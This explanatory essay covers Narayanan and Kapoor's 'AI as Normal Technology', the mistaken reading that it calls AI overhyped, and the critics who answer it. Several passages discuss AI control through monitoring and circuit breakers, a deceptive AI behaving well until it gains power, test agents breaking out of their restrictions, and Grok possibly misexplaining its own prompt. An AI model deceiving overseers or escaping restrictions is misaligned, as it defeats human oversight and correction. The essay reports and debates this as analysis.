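# "AI as Normal Technology" and the mistaken reading that it calls AI unimportant hype

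## What Narayanan and Kapoor mean by "normal technology"

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence is a powerful technology that people can keep under control, and that its effects will spread over decades, much as those of electricity did. The name comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published on 15 April 2025. Some readers have taken "normal" to mean that AI is mundane or overhyped. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that reading. In a September 2025 companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warned that people drawn to the idea by a disappointing new model might have misunderstood it.

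Narayanan is a professor at Princeton University, where Kapoor was a graduate student in 2024 (Spike, 2024). They wrote *AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) to help readers defend themselves against bogus AI products. The book's argument is narrower than its title, which alone could lead someone to class them as sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the word "AI" to "vehicle" in a world with no other word for bikes, trucks and spacecraft, where people argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment while picturing different machines. They most harshly criticise predictive AI, which organisations use to make decisions about people by forecasting their behaviour, as in hiring or criminal justice. They are broadly positive about generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, in the long run. In October 2024, they wrote in their newsletter, since renamed *AI as Normal Technology*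 after the essay, that the book was "not an anti-technology screed".

"AI as Normal Technology" states in its second sentence that to call AI normal "is not to understate its impact". Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal, though both are general-purpose technologies, which people use across most of the economy and which change how much of it works. They are arguing against forecasts, hopeful or fearful, that treat AI as something like a separate species on its way to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. One such forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors published the same month as the essay.

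Narayanan and Kapoor use the statement "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that current AI is a tool, and that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence does not help explain its effects on society. The prediction is that this will remain true for the foreseeable future. They consider this the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. The prescription is to keep treating AI as a tool that people can and should control, which they think requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. A reader can accept one of these and reject another, for instance by agreeing that the chatbots of 2025 were tools but doubting that their successors will be.

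### From invention to diffusion

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction of slow change on a sequence of four steps. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that improve what AI can do. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and for a disruptive technology it can require new habits, new kinds of organisation and new laws. Deployment, meaning making a capability available to users, can be almost instant because software reaches billions of devices at once, but use takes longer.

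Researchers' own habits slow invention. AI researchers sidelined neural networks for decades, and for most of the past decade they have built on a single design, the transformer. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers. Hardware and its cost also limit invention. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one, might remove such limits, but they think a gradual rise in automated research is more likely. They intend their argument for slow impact to hold even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

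At the innovation step, the problem is reliability. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough to justify putting more cars on real roads. Much of the knowledge needed for a product is also tacit, held inside organisations and never written down. Test scores don't reflect these difficulties. GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which rewards the recall that language models are good at. But as Narayanan says in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide deck on the World Bank's website, "Lawyers' job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day." The tasks that would change the legal profession most, such as preparing filings, are hard to score because they have no single right answer.

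The central figures on adoption come from Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, most of them rarely. It accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, which translates into a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The same researchers reported that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20% of adults within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores both hours of use and price, since a PC was expensive and a chatbot can be free. The objection is fair, but a low share of working hours after two years could fit either slow diffusion or the start of fast diffusion.

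Diffusion is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier work with colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Regulators often require caution in these areas. Innovation and diffusion also depend on each other, because developers learn what to fix by watching people use a product, and people use it more once it works.

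### Factories and hospitals

Electrification is the essay's main historical precedent. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric dynamos barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Inertia was part of the reason, but factory owners who did switch to electricity also found that it did not save them much. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line. This required giving workers more autonomy and hiring and training them differently, and firms could only learn how by trying. The IMF (2025) describes similar changes with other technologies, as steam moved workers into factories and computing reshaped firms' administration. It also gives a simpler reason for delay. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to lift overall growth.

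A modern example is a tool that Epic, a maker of hospital software, built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during testing the model used information from after the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that, in a University of Michigan study, the tool caught just 7% of the sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, for whom an alert mattered most. Epic disputed the study, objecting that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients and had defined sepsis differently.

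The hospital case supports the argument less well than the factories do. The Michigan hospital was already using the tool when its researchers looked for independent validations and found none in print. The case is good evidence that high-stakes products need slow testing, but weaker evidence that they always get it. Both examples rely on Narayanan and Kapoor's stated assumption that AI is similar enough to past technologies that the old patterns should hold unless specific evidence points the other way.

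### Work, control and two predictions

The second part of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a world with AI far more advanced than in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They argue that humans need not lose control as a result, because capability is different from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will acquire power, so they work on alignment, the attempt to make AI act as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the systems from gaining that power.

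Their methods of control come largely from engineering and computer security: audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a threshold, and the rule that a program gets access only to what its task requires. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because that would waste most of the benefit of automation or lead the person to approve decisions without checking them. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of this kind of control and of specifying what AI should do. They point out that industrialisation changed work about as thoroughly, when people who had laboured by hand came to run machines. In the slides, Narayanan adds the case of radiology. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but projections now show the profession growing for decades, even though nobody seems to have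 identified a capability in which radiologists beat AI. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that make their view easier to test. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think skilled forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy, since elections involve a good deal of chance that no forecaster can remove, unlike chess, which machines win easily through fast calculation. On persuasion, they object that existing tests put too little at stake for the subjects, who merely report a belief or give up a £20 bonus to charity. They concede that both predictions need to be more precise, for example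 about how much to allow for human impatience. They also don't put a number on "meaningfully", so both sides could claim to be right if AI won narrowly.

### Risks and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think accidents are mainly the responsibility of the companies that build and deploy AI, with regulation filling the gaps that market incentives leave. They treat arms races, in which competitors cut corners on safety, as an old problem with known remedies, citing steamboats, meatpacking and aviation. They find self-driving cars an encouraging example because the cautious Waymo outlasted the more aggressive Cruise. They are not encouraged by social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product and regulators have been slow. They leave military AI out of the analysis, a large omission in a discussion of arms races.

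Narayanan and Kapoor put little faith in training models to refuse requests as a defence against misuse. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so they consider spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff better defences. This argument does not depend on slow diffusion. An attacker does not have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI, as they note in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

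Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI pursues something its makers never intended, "speculative". By this they mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until further measurements resolved the question. They doubt such a catastrophe because, they argue, organisations hand over consequential decisions only after a system has proved itself on lesser ones. The standard reply is that a deceptive AI would behave well until it had power. They answer that deception is an important engineering problem and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect, though this answer depends on detection methods keeping up.

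Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, the risks that matter most are inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. They therefore favor resilience, which means building society's capacity to absorb and respond to harms that nobody can predict. Many resilience measures would help under any forecast, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They acknowledge that other measures, such as encouraging openly released models, would spread power more widely but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. They reject nonproliferation, meaning limits on who may obtain powerful AI, because the knowledge is already widespread and because dependence on a few companies' models creates single points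 of failure.

### Claims often attributed to the essay

| Claim | Made or denied | Narayanan and Kapoor's position |
|---|---|---|
| AI is hype | Denied | AI belongs with electricity and the internet. |
| Progress will stall | Denied | Capabilities will probably keep increasing. |
| Effects will take decades | Made | This applies to transformative economic and social effects; misuse can come sooner. |
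| People can stay in control | Made | Control takes continuing work, and regulation should support it. |
| AI carries no serious risk | Denied | Systemic harms are the most pressing; catastrophic misalignment is speculative. |

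## Readers who took "normal" to mean mundane or overhyped

The mistaken view that Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI trivial, mundane or overhyped is easier to find in their replies than in anyone else's writing. Nobody has surveyed the essay's readers, so nobody knows how common the misreading is. The evidence consists of Narayanan and Kapoor's own reports of being misunderstood and a handful of dated texts, most of which contain only part of the mistake. Their reports may not reflect typical readers, because authors hear mainly from people who write to them or argue with them in public.

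Kapoor was already correcting the reading of "normal" as mundane or overhyped in July 2025, three months after the essay appeared, when he was a guest on a podcast from Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi. According to the notes for the episode, *Beyond Superintelligence* (Singh and Kapoor, 2025), in calling AI a normal technology he rejects both the claim that superintelligence is imminent and the dismissal of AI as a passing fad.

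### The GPT-5 episode

Many people had expected GPT-5 to be a large step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. When it was released in August 2025, it seemed to them a modest improvement. The columnist Ezra Klein (2025), in *Living with ChatGPT already feels normal*, described a "commentariat consensus" that the model was a dud and perhaps a sign that AI progress was stalling. He disagreed, and wrote that GPT-5 filled him with "wonder and nerves".

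Interest in the essay surged at the same time, and some of it seems to have come from people who expected a leap, did not get one, and concluded that AI progress must be slowing and AI must therefore be a normal technology. The clearest dated example is *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)*, an August 2025 newsletter post by the journalist Max Read. Read found Narayanan and Kapoor's argument convincing on its merits and also "increasingly confirmed by events", such as the release of GPT-5, which he called "a pretty normal upgrade". "Normal" in that phrase means unexciting, whereas the essay counts even electricity as a normal technology.

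Read draws the inference from GPT-5 but does not hold the rest of the hype reading, since he does not think AI is unimportant. Most of his post is about users who grieved when OpenAI replaced a friendlier model, and about Meta's permissive rules for chatbots that talk to children. He calls this normal because Silicon Valley has sold products that foster dependence for almost two decades. He also thinks chatbots may be worse for people than social media.

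That same month, Dave Karpf borrowed Read's title in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism* to sum up the public reaction. Karpf argued that people had mistaken the steep part of an S-shaped curve for endless exponential growth, and that AI was following the standard pattern for the diffusion of an innovation. His argument conflates how good the models are with how many people use them, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat separately.

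*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, called the surge of interest "strange". The forecast of slow effects in "AI as Normal Technology" does not depend on slow progress in capabilities, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough the next day should change whether people accept it. The guide also asked how good people's evidence could have been if one update to one product changed their minds about where AI was heading.

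The authors also saw GPT-5 itself differently, as a particularly good example of AI companies turning their attention from models to products. ChatGPT had offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, for almost a year, but fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. GPT-5 came with a switcher that picks the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. By this measure the release was a success, because it got people to use an existing capability.

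Kapoor had made a similar point in August, telling the Financial Times that AI companies were "slowly coming to terms with" the fact that they are building infrastructure for products, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-5*. The Financial Times article asked whether AI was hitting a wall, so a reader could easily have taken the remark as support for a claim Kapoor does not make.

Mowshowitz disputed the premise that GPT-5 showed progress to be slowing. He agreed that OpenAI had botched the release and overhyped the model. But he thought the advance looked small mainly because OpenAI had already released several strong models since GPT-4, and because many people were judging GPT-5's fast version instead of the thinking one. He quoted Dean Ball, who considered the improvement between April 2024 and April 2025 larger than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz expects AGI and disagrees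 with Narayanan and Kapoor about a great deal, but he too thought the disappointment was poor evidence.

The guide goes a little too far in telling readers to ignore individual models. Forecasts like AI 2027 depend on rapid growth in capabilities, so a weak release is some evidence against them, and a reader undecided between the two views could reasonably move slightly towards Narayanan and Kapoor's. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives, so a breakthrough of that kind should change some minds.

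It is also unclear how much of the surge came from disappointment. Narayanan and Kapoor infer the cause from the timing and present it as a reasonable guess. But they also mention that the New York Times had published three opinion pieces discussing the essay within the previous month, which would have brought in readers whatever they thought of GPT-5. Klein's column, one of the three, was reprinted in the Oman Observer as *How GPT-5 surprised me*. It explains that the outside world puts "a speed limit" on AI and repeats the comparison with electricity. David Wallace-Wells (2025), in *We're already living in the post-A.I. future*, connected the essay's popularity to a general cooling of expectations, with GPT-5's poor reviews as one sign of it. He then pointed out that electricity and the internet are normal to us now, "having utterly changed the world". Both columnists understood the essay,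 even though they discussed it alongside a disappointing model.

### The authors' corrections

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they could have been more explicit that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Their message, they write, is not "nothing to see here, move along". Cars and social media were normal technologies in their sense, and both had social effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone. Chatbots are already having such effects. AI companions and "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot's flattery feeds a user's delusions, surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted did not materialise.

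Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a forecast from the opposing camp, "What 2026 looks like", which Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of AI 2027, wrote in 2021 about the following five years. They call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". Its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo conceded to one of them on a podcast. They conclude that unpredictability makes AI a more serious challenge for institutions, which have to respond to effects they could not foresee. A reader who takes "normal" as reassurance would conclude the opposite.

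The guide says the view in "AI as Normal Technology" could count as sceptical only inside "the Silicon Valley bubble", and it asks readers not to be fooled by the title. It says AI will not go away or shrink into a niche like cryptocurrency that most people can ignore. It also says that its expectations for AI's effect on labour seem to be at the more aggressive end of the range among economists who study the subject. The guide names no economists and gives no figures, so this comparison is hard to check, but it fits the thorough change in human work that the essay predicts.

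The guide also suggests why the misreading keeps coming back. Many readers already accept that technologies affect society slowly and through institutions, so the thesis seems almost tautological to them, and they look for a more specific meaning in "normal". The essay also appealed to people who were tired of hype. After it was published, Narayanan and Kapoor talked to many people in charge of AI strategy in various industries who had been thinking along the same lines but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. Readers who welcomed the essay as relief from hype may well remember it as an argument against hype.

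Narayanan made the same correction ten months later, in a keynote on 9 July 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, one of the main gatherings of AI researchers. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told the audience that calling AI normal does not mean that it is "just like a hammer or a toothbrush". He described AI as a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution and repeated that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics. People often hear the word "normal" and assume they know what it means, he said, although "AI as Normal Technology" runs to 15,000 words and sets out a causal model.

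The rest of the keynote is hard to reconcile with the hype reading. Narayanan said that AI capabilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly, and that the jobs of the future would be radically different. He still considered the framework correct "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, such as recursive self-improvement. He had held the same position in the slump after GPT-5, as the guide advises. But the guide had mentioned the exception for a discontinuity only in a footnote, and he now made it part of his opening argument.

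### Audrey Watters and "mainstream and mundane technologies"

The fullest and most recent hostile example is a talk that Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, gave on 23 November 2026 in a California State University series on AI in education. The published text, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), quotes the essay's opening, including the sentence about not understating AI's impact. But several paragraphs later, Watters says that to call AI normal is to argue that it is no "earth-shattering" development and simply the latest in "a long line of mainstream and mundane technologies".

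That summary is half right. Narayanan and Kapoor do deny that AI will end the world, and they do place it in a long line of technologies. But the passage she had just quoted includes electricity and the internet in that line, and few people would deny that those shattered the world that came before them. "Mainstream" fairly describes what they became, but Narayanan and Kapoor had rejected the word "mundane" in a heading of their guide fourteen months earlier.

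Watters allows that hers may be "a very ungenerous reading", and that the authors may have moved on since. She also credits them with pushing back against both hype and predictions of doom, and she shares their objection to stories in which technology has all the agency and humans have none. But the move from *AI Snake Oil* to "normal technology" bothers her. She asks what changed, and suggests that either AI now works as advertised, which she denies, or society has grown used to the fraud. The authors' explanation is that the book was about AI's present and near-term effects, while the essay is about the medium term.

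Watters's main argument, which does not depend on the word "mundane", is that placing AI in a line of earlier technologies tells a story in which science and technology always move towards "progress" and everybody else has to go along. She counters this story with the work of the historian David Noble, whose book *Forces of Production* traces how scientific, corporate and military interests shaped computer-based automation in post-war America. Noble argued that scientists and engineers work within limits set by company owners and government agencies, rather than as independent agents of progress, and that their pose of neutrality protects them from political scrutiny. Watters wants people to treat AI in the same way, as a set of decisions that somebody with power made and that others can refuse.

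If Watters means that Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI's course as inevitable, she misreads them. "AI as Normal Technology," their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explicitly rejects technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adjust. The guide calls this rejection one of the essay's core premises. It also stresses that human and political choices could still lead to radically different futures, even the one described in AI 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with Watters when she tells her audience that they have a choice.

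Her question about power is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor say that "we" can and should stay in control of AI, and the guide defines "we" as individuals, organisations, institutions and policymakers. Those groups want different things, and some have far more say than others. "AI as Normal Technology" does list the concentration of power among the most important risks, but it uses its main historical example, electrification, to explain why productivity gains took so long to arrive. A historian like Noble would also ask who chose the new machines and who benefited from them. A reader can accept the essay's claims about the size and speed of AI's effects and still think it says too little about these questions.

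### Other readers

Beyond Read and Watters, dated examples are scarce and weak. Some use the phrase independently of the essay. According to a caption in The Star's *Technologists to AI cheerleaders* (2025), an article about the "creepy" claims of AI executives, those who know AI best wish people would talk about it like a "normal technology". Pavel Samsonov's *LLMs are just normal technology. But tech is just a normal medium* (2026) adds "just" to the phrase and uses it against the mystique around language models. It starts from a 1985 interview in which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum complained that the computer was a solution looking for a problem. Both texts are weak evidence of how people read Narayanan and Kapoor, but they show that "normal technology" can be used to dismiss hype, and some people may first meet the phrase that way.

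Even friendly summaries can suggest the hype reading in one line and contradict it in the next. The economist Amitrajeet Batabyal (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses a subtitle saying that the biggest revolution may be "surprisingly ordinary", but his text calls AI "just another, albeit powerful, technology". An article in Quartz describes AI as possibly "genuinely important but ultimately ordinary", and a few lines later says that normal does not mean insignificant. Someone who read only the headline or the first of these phrases could conclude that "AI as Normal Technology" calls AI unimportant.

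In *GenAI as Normal Technology *Adoption**, Lee Vinsel (2026), a scholar of technology studies, calls the way people have taken up generative AI so far "boring". He presents this as his own judgement, not as a reading of "AI as Normal Technology", which he mentions only to say that his title is a homage to it. He argues that most people adopt a tool slowly, once others have shown them that it is useful, and that AI has been no exception. He also told his audience of historians that AI tools are already useful for historical research.

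The journalist Derek Thompson described the claim correctly in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026). He wrote that Narayanan and Kapoor "did not claim that artificial intelligence was boring or unimportant" and that they grouped it with electricity, the car and the internet. He then listed what has been normal for such technologies: financial bubbles, monopolies that governments had to rein in, lost jobs, a dangerous early period before regulation caught up, and arms races between attackers and defenders. His examples include railways, Standard Oil and the American meatpacking industry.

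## Critics who say the word "normal" is the problem

Some critics understand that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have large effects, but still object to the word "normal." In everyday speech it means ordinary or expected. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to deny that AI is exceptional in the way a new species or an all-powerful machine mind would be. Electricity was normal in their sense, though it was hardly ordinary when it arrived. Readers who have followed the debate about superintelligence will probably understand the intended contrast. Others have to learn it from the essay's second sentence, which people who see only the title don't read.

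Many readers knew the authors for *AI Snake Oil*, a book about AI that does not work, which probably added to the confusion. The law scholar Paul Ohm reviewed their work in June 2026 for Jotwell, an online journal where academics recommend recent writing they admire. He thinks the title *AI Snake Oil* fits only the half of the book about predictive AI, and he suspects that the publisher's marketing department chose it. Someone who knew only the titles of the book and the essay could easily conclude that the authors had first called AI fake and were now calling it dull.

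Headline writers made the claim sound even smaller. In September 2025 The Economist ran an article called "What if artificial intelligence is just a 'normal' technology?", which Narayanan and Kapoor list among their press coverage in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. The word "just" makes a comparison with electricity sound like a demotion. The audio version, *New normal*, has the subtitle "an understated view of AI", but the view is understated only compared with predictions of utopia or apocalypse. The audio version's description is more accurate, since it presents the claim that AI might not differ so much from earlier technological revolutions.

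The Economist's headline also adds an "a" that Narayanan and Kapoor left out on purpose. They explain in the guide that they wrote "normal technology", not "a normal technology", because their view covers everything people call AI, and similar technologies that go by other names, not just one kind such as large language models. They also say they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

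Few readers will notice a distinction that depends on the missing "a" in "AI as Normal Technology". The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, added the "a" when it named the essay in its reply. The reply's title, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also treats the dispute as one about sorting technologies into normal and abnormal, which Narayanan and Kapoor say is not their aim. But they had encouraged this themselves. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they offered predictions that could show "whether or not AI is behaving like normal technology", a test that makes sense only if a technology can fail to be normal.

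### Too strange to call normal

Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), is "deeply sympathetic" to the argument and adds evidence for it. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet it has 55% more radiologists than when Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them. But Zuckerman worries that the word "normal" implies that AI systems behave in the understandable ways of earlier technologies, which he thinks they do not.

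Zuckerman's main example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. For about a day in May 2025, Grok answered most questions, even ones about the weather, with debunked claims of a "white genocide" of South African farmers. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci attributed this to the system prompt, the instructions a company sends to a chatbot with each user's question. She suspected that an engineer had mistakenly applied an instruction about South Africa to every topic. But Tufekci had learned the prompt's contents from Grok itself, and Zuckerman points out that Grok may have given her a plausible but false explanation.

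Zuckerman learned to program more than 40 years ago, when a surprising result usually meant that the programmer had made a mistake, because the computer reliably followed its instructions. Large AI models instead reproduce patterns from billions of documents, and companies then try to restrain them with long lists of rules. The leaked system prompt of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, contained hundreds of rules, including one against citing a particular white supremacist by name.

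Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer, because their framework is about the relationship between technology and society, regardless of how the technology works inside. They even cite AI's opacity as a reason to expect slow diffusion, arguing that the harder a model is to understand, the harder it is to anticipate every condition in which people will use it. One of their examples is "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for so long.

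AI's strangeness therefore supports their forecast of slow adoption in hospitals and courts. It fits less well with their confidence that AI can be controlled, since audits and circuit breakers work best when engineers know roughly how a system might fail. Zuckerman does not take his objection that far. He does have a good point about the word "normal", because readers wouldn't guess from it that the argument depends partly on AI being hard to understand.

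Watters finds the word odd for another reason. In her November 2026 talk, she listed the hacks, outages and stock market jolts of the preceding weeks and said it seemed strange to call any aspect of AI, or of this moment in history, normal. Her objection applies to "normal" in the sense of calm. Narayanan and Kapoor never promised calm, and they compare AI to industrialisation, which was not a calm period.

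### Too large to call normal

The word "normal" is also an awkward fit for the change in human work that Narayanan and Kapoor predict. They call it a "near-total redefinition of the concept of work" and count it as normal because industrialisation has already brought one, but most people living through such a change would not call it normal.

The precedent is also imperfect because industrial machines mostly took over physical and repetitive tasks, and more people gradually moved into jobs that depended on thinking. If AI takes over much of the thinking, it is less clear what people would move to next. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that automated work becomes cheap, so people will turn to whatever machines do not yet do, including tasks that may not exist today. Past automation followed this pattern, but they are extending it to machines that can do a much wider range of things.

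Very capable AI would also raise questions that earlier technologies, such as electric motors, did not. If a company's managers could hand most of their decisions to a machine, people would probably argue about whether it was conscious and whether it had rights. Reaching such a world gradually would be more normal than reaching it overnight, but it would still be a strange world.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they mean "normal" only as the opposite of superintelligence and sudden takeoff. That definition covers everything from the chatbots of 2025 to a second industrial revolution, so readers learn very little from the word about how large a change to expect, which many of them want to know.

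### The case for the word

Ohm defends the label in his review for Jotwell. He thinks it could become a slogan like "Code is Law" or "Surveillance Capitalism", and he expects it to cause "constructive misinterpretation". He seems to mean that people will ask how anyone could call generative AI normal, then learn that the authors mean normal compared with the most extreme claims about AGI. This works only if people ask, and a month after Ohm's review, Narayanan was still correcting the misreading in his keynote to AI researchers.

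Ohm himself makes a mistake when he quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that people will be better able to prepare for what comes next once "the scenario we describe in Part II materializes". He replaces those words with a bracketed phrase about AI models achieving superintelligence. But Part II of the essay describes a world with advanced AI and no superintelligence, a concept that Narayanan and Kapoor consider incoherent as people usually define it. Ohm therefore makes them seem to postpone preparations for something they do not expect to happen. This mistake is very different from reading the essay as calling AI hype, and Ohm made it as an admirer who had read four of their works.

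Ohm also likes the label because it appeals to many different people. He calls it a "rhetorical shrink ray" that reduces grandiose claims to their proper size, so that scholars of AI bias, state legislators and people who refuse to use AI on campus can all adopt it. Ohm accepts the label but agrees with only part of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. He thinks they rely too much on resilience, and he would rather confront the small group of investors who stand to profit from AGI.

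Ohm thinks the label's most important effect may be to place the burden of proof on those who say that AI will be unlike any earlier technology. That seems fair to ask of people who predict something unprecedented, but Narayanan and Kapoor also make forecasts that need evidence. If "normal" does not sound like a claim, readers may accept those forecasts without checking them. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and its author admits to sharing the wish. That wish is a reason to look closely at what the thesis includes, though it is not evidence against the thesis.

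### A weak claim and several strong ones

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the guide that the word "normal" may be why some readers misunderstood them, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They decided against it because it would not have signalled that they were offering an alternative to the superintelligence worldview. This was reasonable, since everyone agrees that AI is technology. The shorter title would have been hard to misread, but it would have given people little reason to read the essay.

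They also reply that the thesis is "a very weak claim" that anyone who shares their understanding of how AI affects society already accepts. They think it is still worth stating because people who expect superintelligence find a contradictory view just as obvious.

Part of the thesis is hard to deny. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a long chain of causes separates an increase in AI's capabilities from its effects on society. Benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, so people have many opportunities to shape them. But they also say that there is less need to worry about how fast capabilities develop, and that all of this would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Someone could accept the long chain but reject both conclusions, for example because they expect advanced AI to shorten the chain.

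The essay makes even stronger claims, including that diffusion takes "decades, not years" and that people can stay in control of AI without technical breakthroughs. The guide adds that control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project lists six theses that it disputes, including that diffusion is slow and that control is enough, but not the weak claim. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale". The weak claim is nearly a tautology and could hardly fail in that way, so they must have had the stronger claims in mind.

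Kapoor and Narayanan's position on control shows why the difference matters. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they revised some of their views after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their restrictions. They admitted they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and evaluating a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They maintain that known methods would have prevented the most prominent incident, but they now say that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem and that more capable agents will require research into better methods.

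The weak claim, that people had a chance to prevent the harm, is true here because OpenAI chose how to run its tests and could have chosen differently. But this does not show that control is easy, that companies will take the chance next time, or that existing methods will be enough for more capable systems. Kapoor and Narayanan do not rely on this defence. They argue separately that control can keep pace with AI's capabilities, given the right investment and policies, and call themselves "cautiously optimistic". They were less guarded a year earlier.

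The same episode also challenges the weak claim. According to the guide, risks are realised when AI is deployed, "not when it is developed", yet these agents caused trouble before any public release. A defender could reply that a company deploys a model as soon as it lets the model act on the outside world. But then no counterexample would be possible, because the claim would mean only that AI affects the world once it is able to.

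## Critics who accept that the claim is large and still reject it

The most serious critics of "AI as Normal Technology" understand that Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with electricity is a forecast of large effects. They reject it because they expect larger and faster ones. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, made this case in a 2025 reply for the AI Futures Project. He considers Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents", and he shares many of their policy recommendations.

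One passage in Alexander's reply comes close to the hype reading. He says that Narayanan and Kapoor's methods of control might work indefinitely in their scenario, where AI stays "minimally-intelligent and unagentic". But they describe AI far more advanced than that of 2025, in a passage Alexander quotes later. The error doesn't affect his main argument, because he expects AI to go well beyond whatever level they have in mind.

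### Self-improvement and the limits outside the machine

Alexander expects AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years. The mathematician I. J. Good described this idea in 1965, as Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Alexander thinks the resulting models would be so capable that present arguments about what AI cannot do would no longer matter.

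Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation in AI research to increase gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement arrives. Alexander replies that he doesn't expect such a moment either, but that an exponential curve, like the face of Mount Everest, can be continuous and still dangerously steep.

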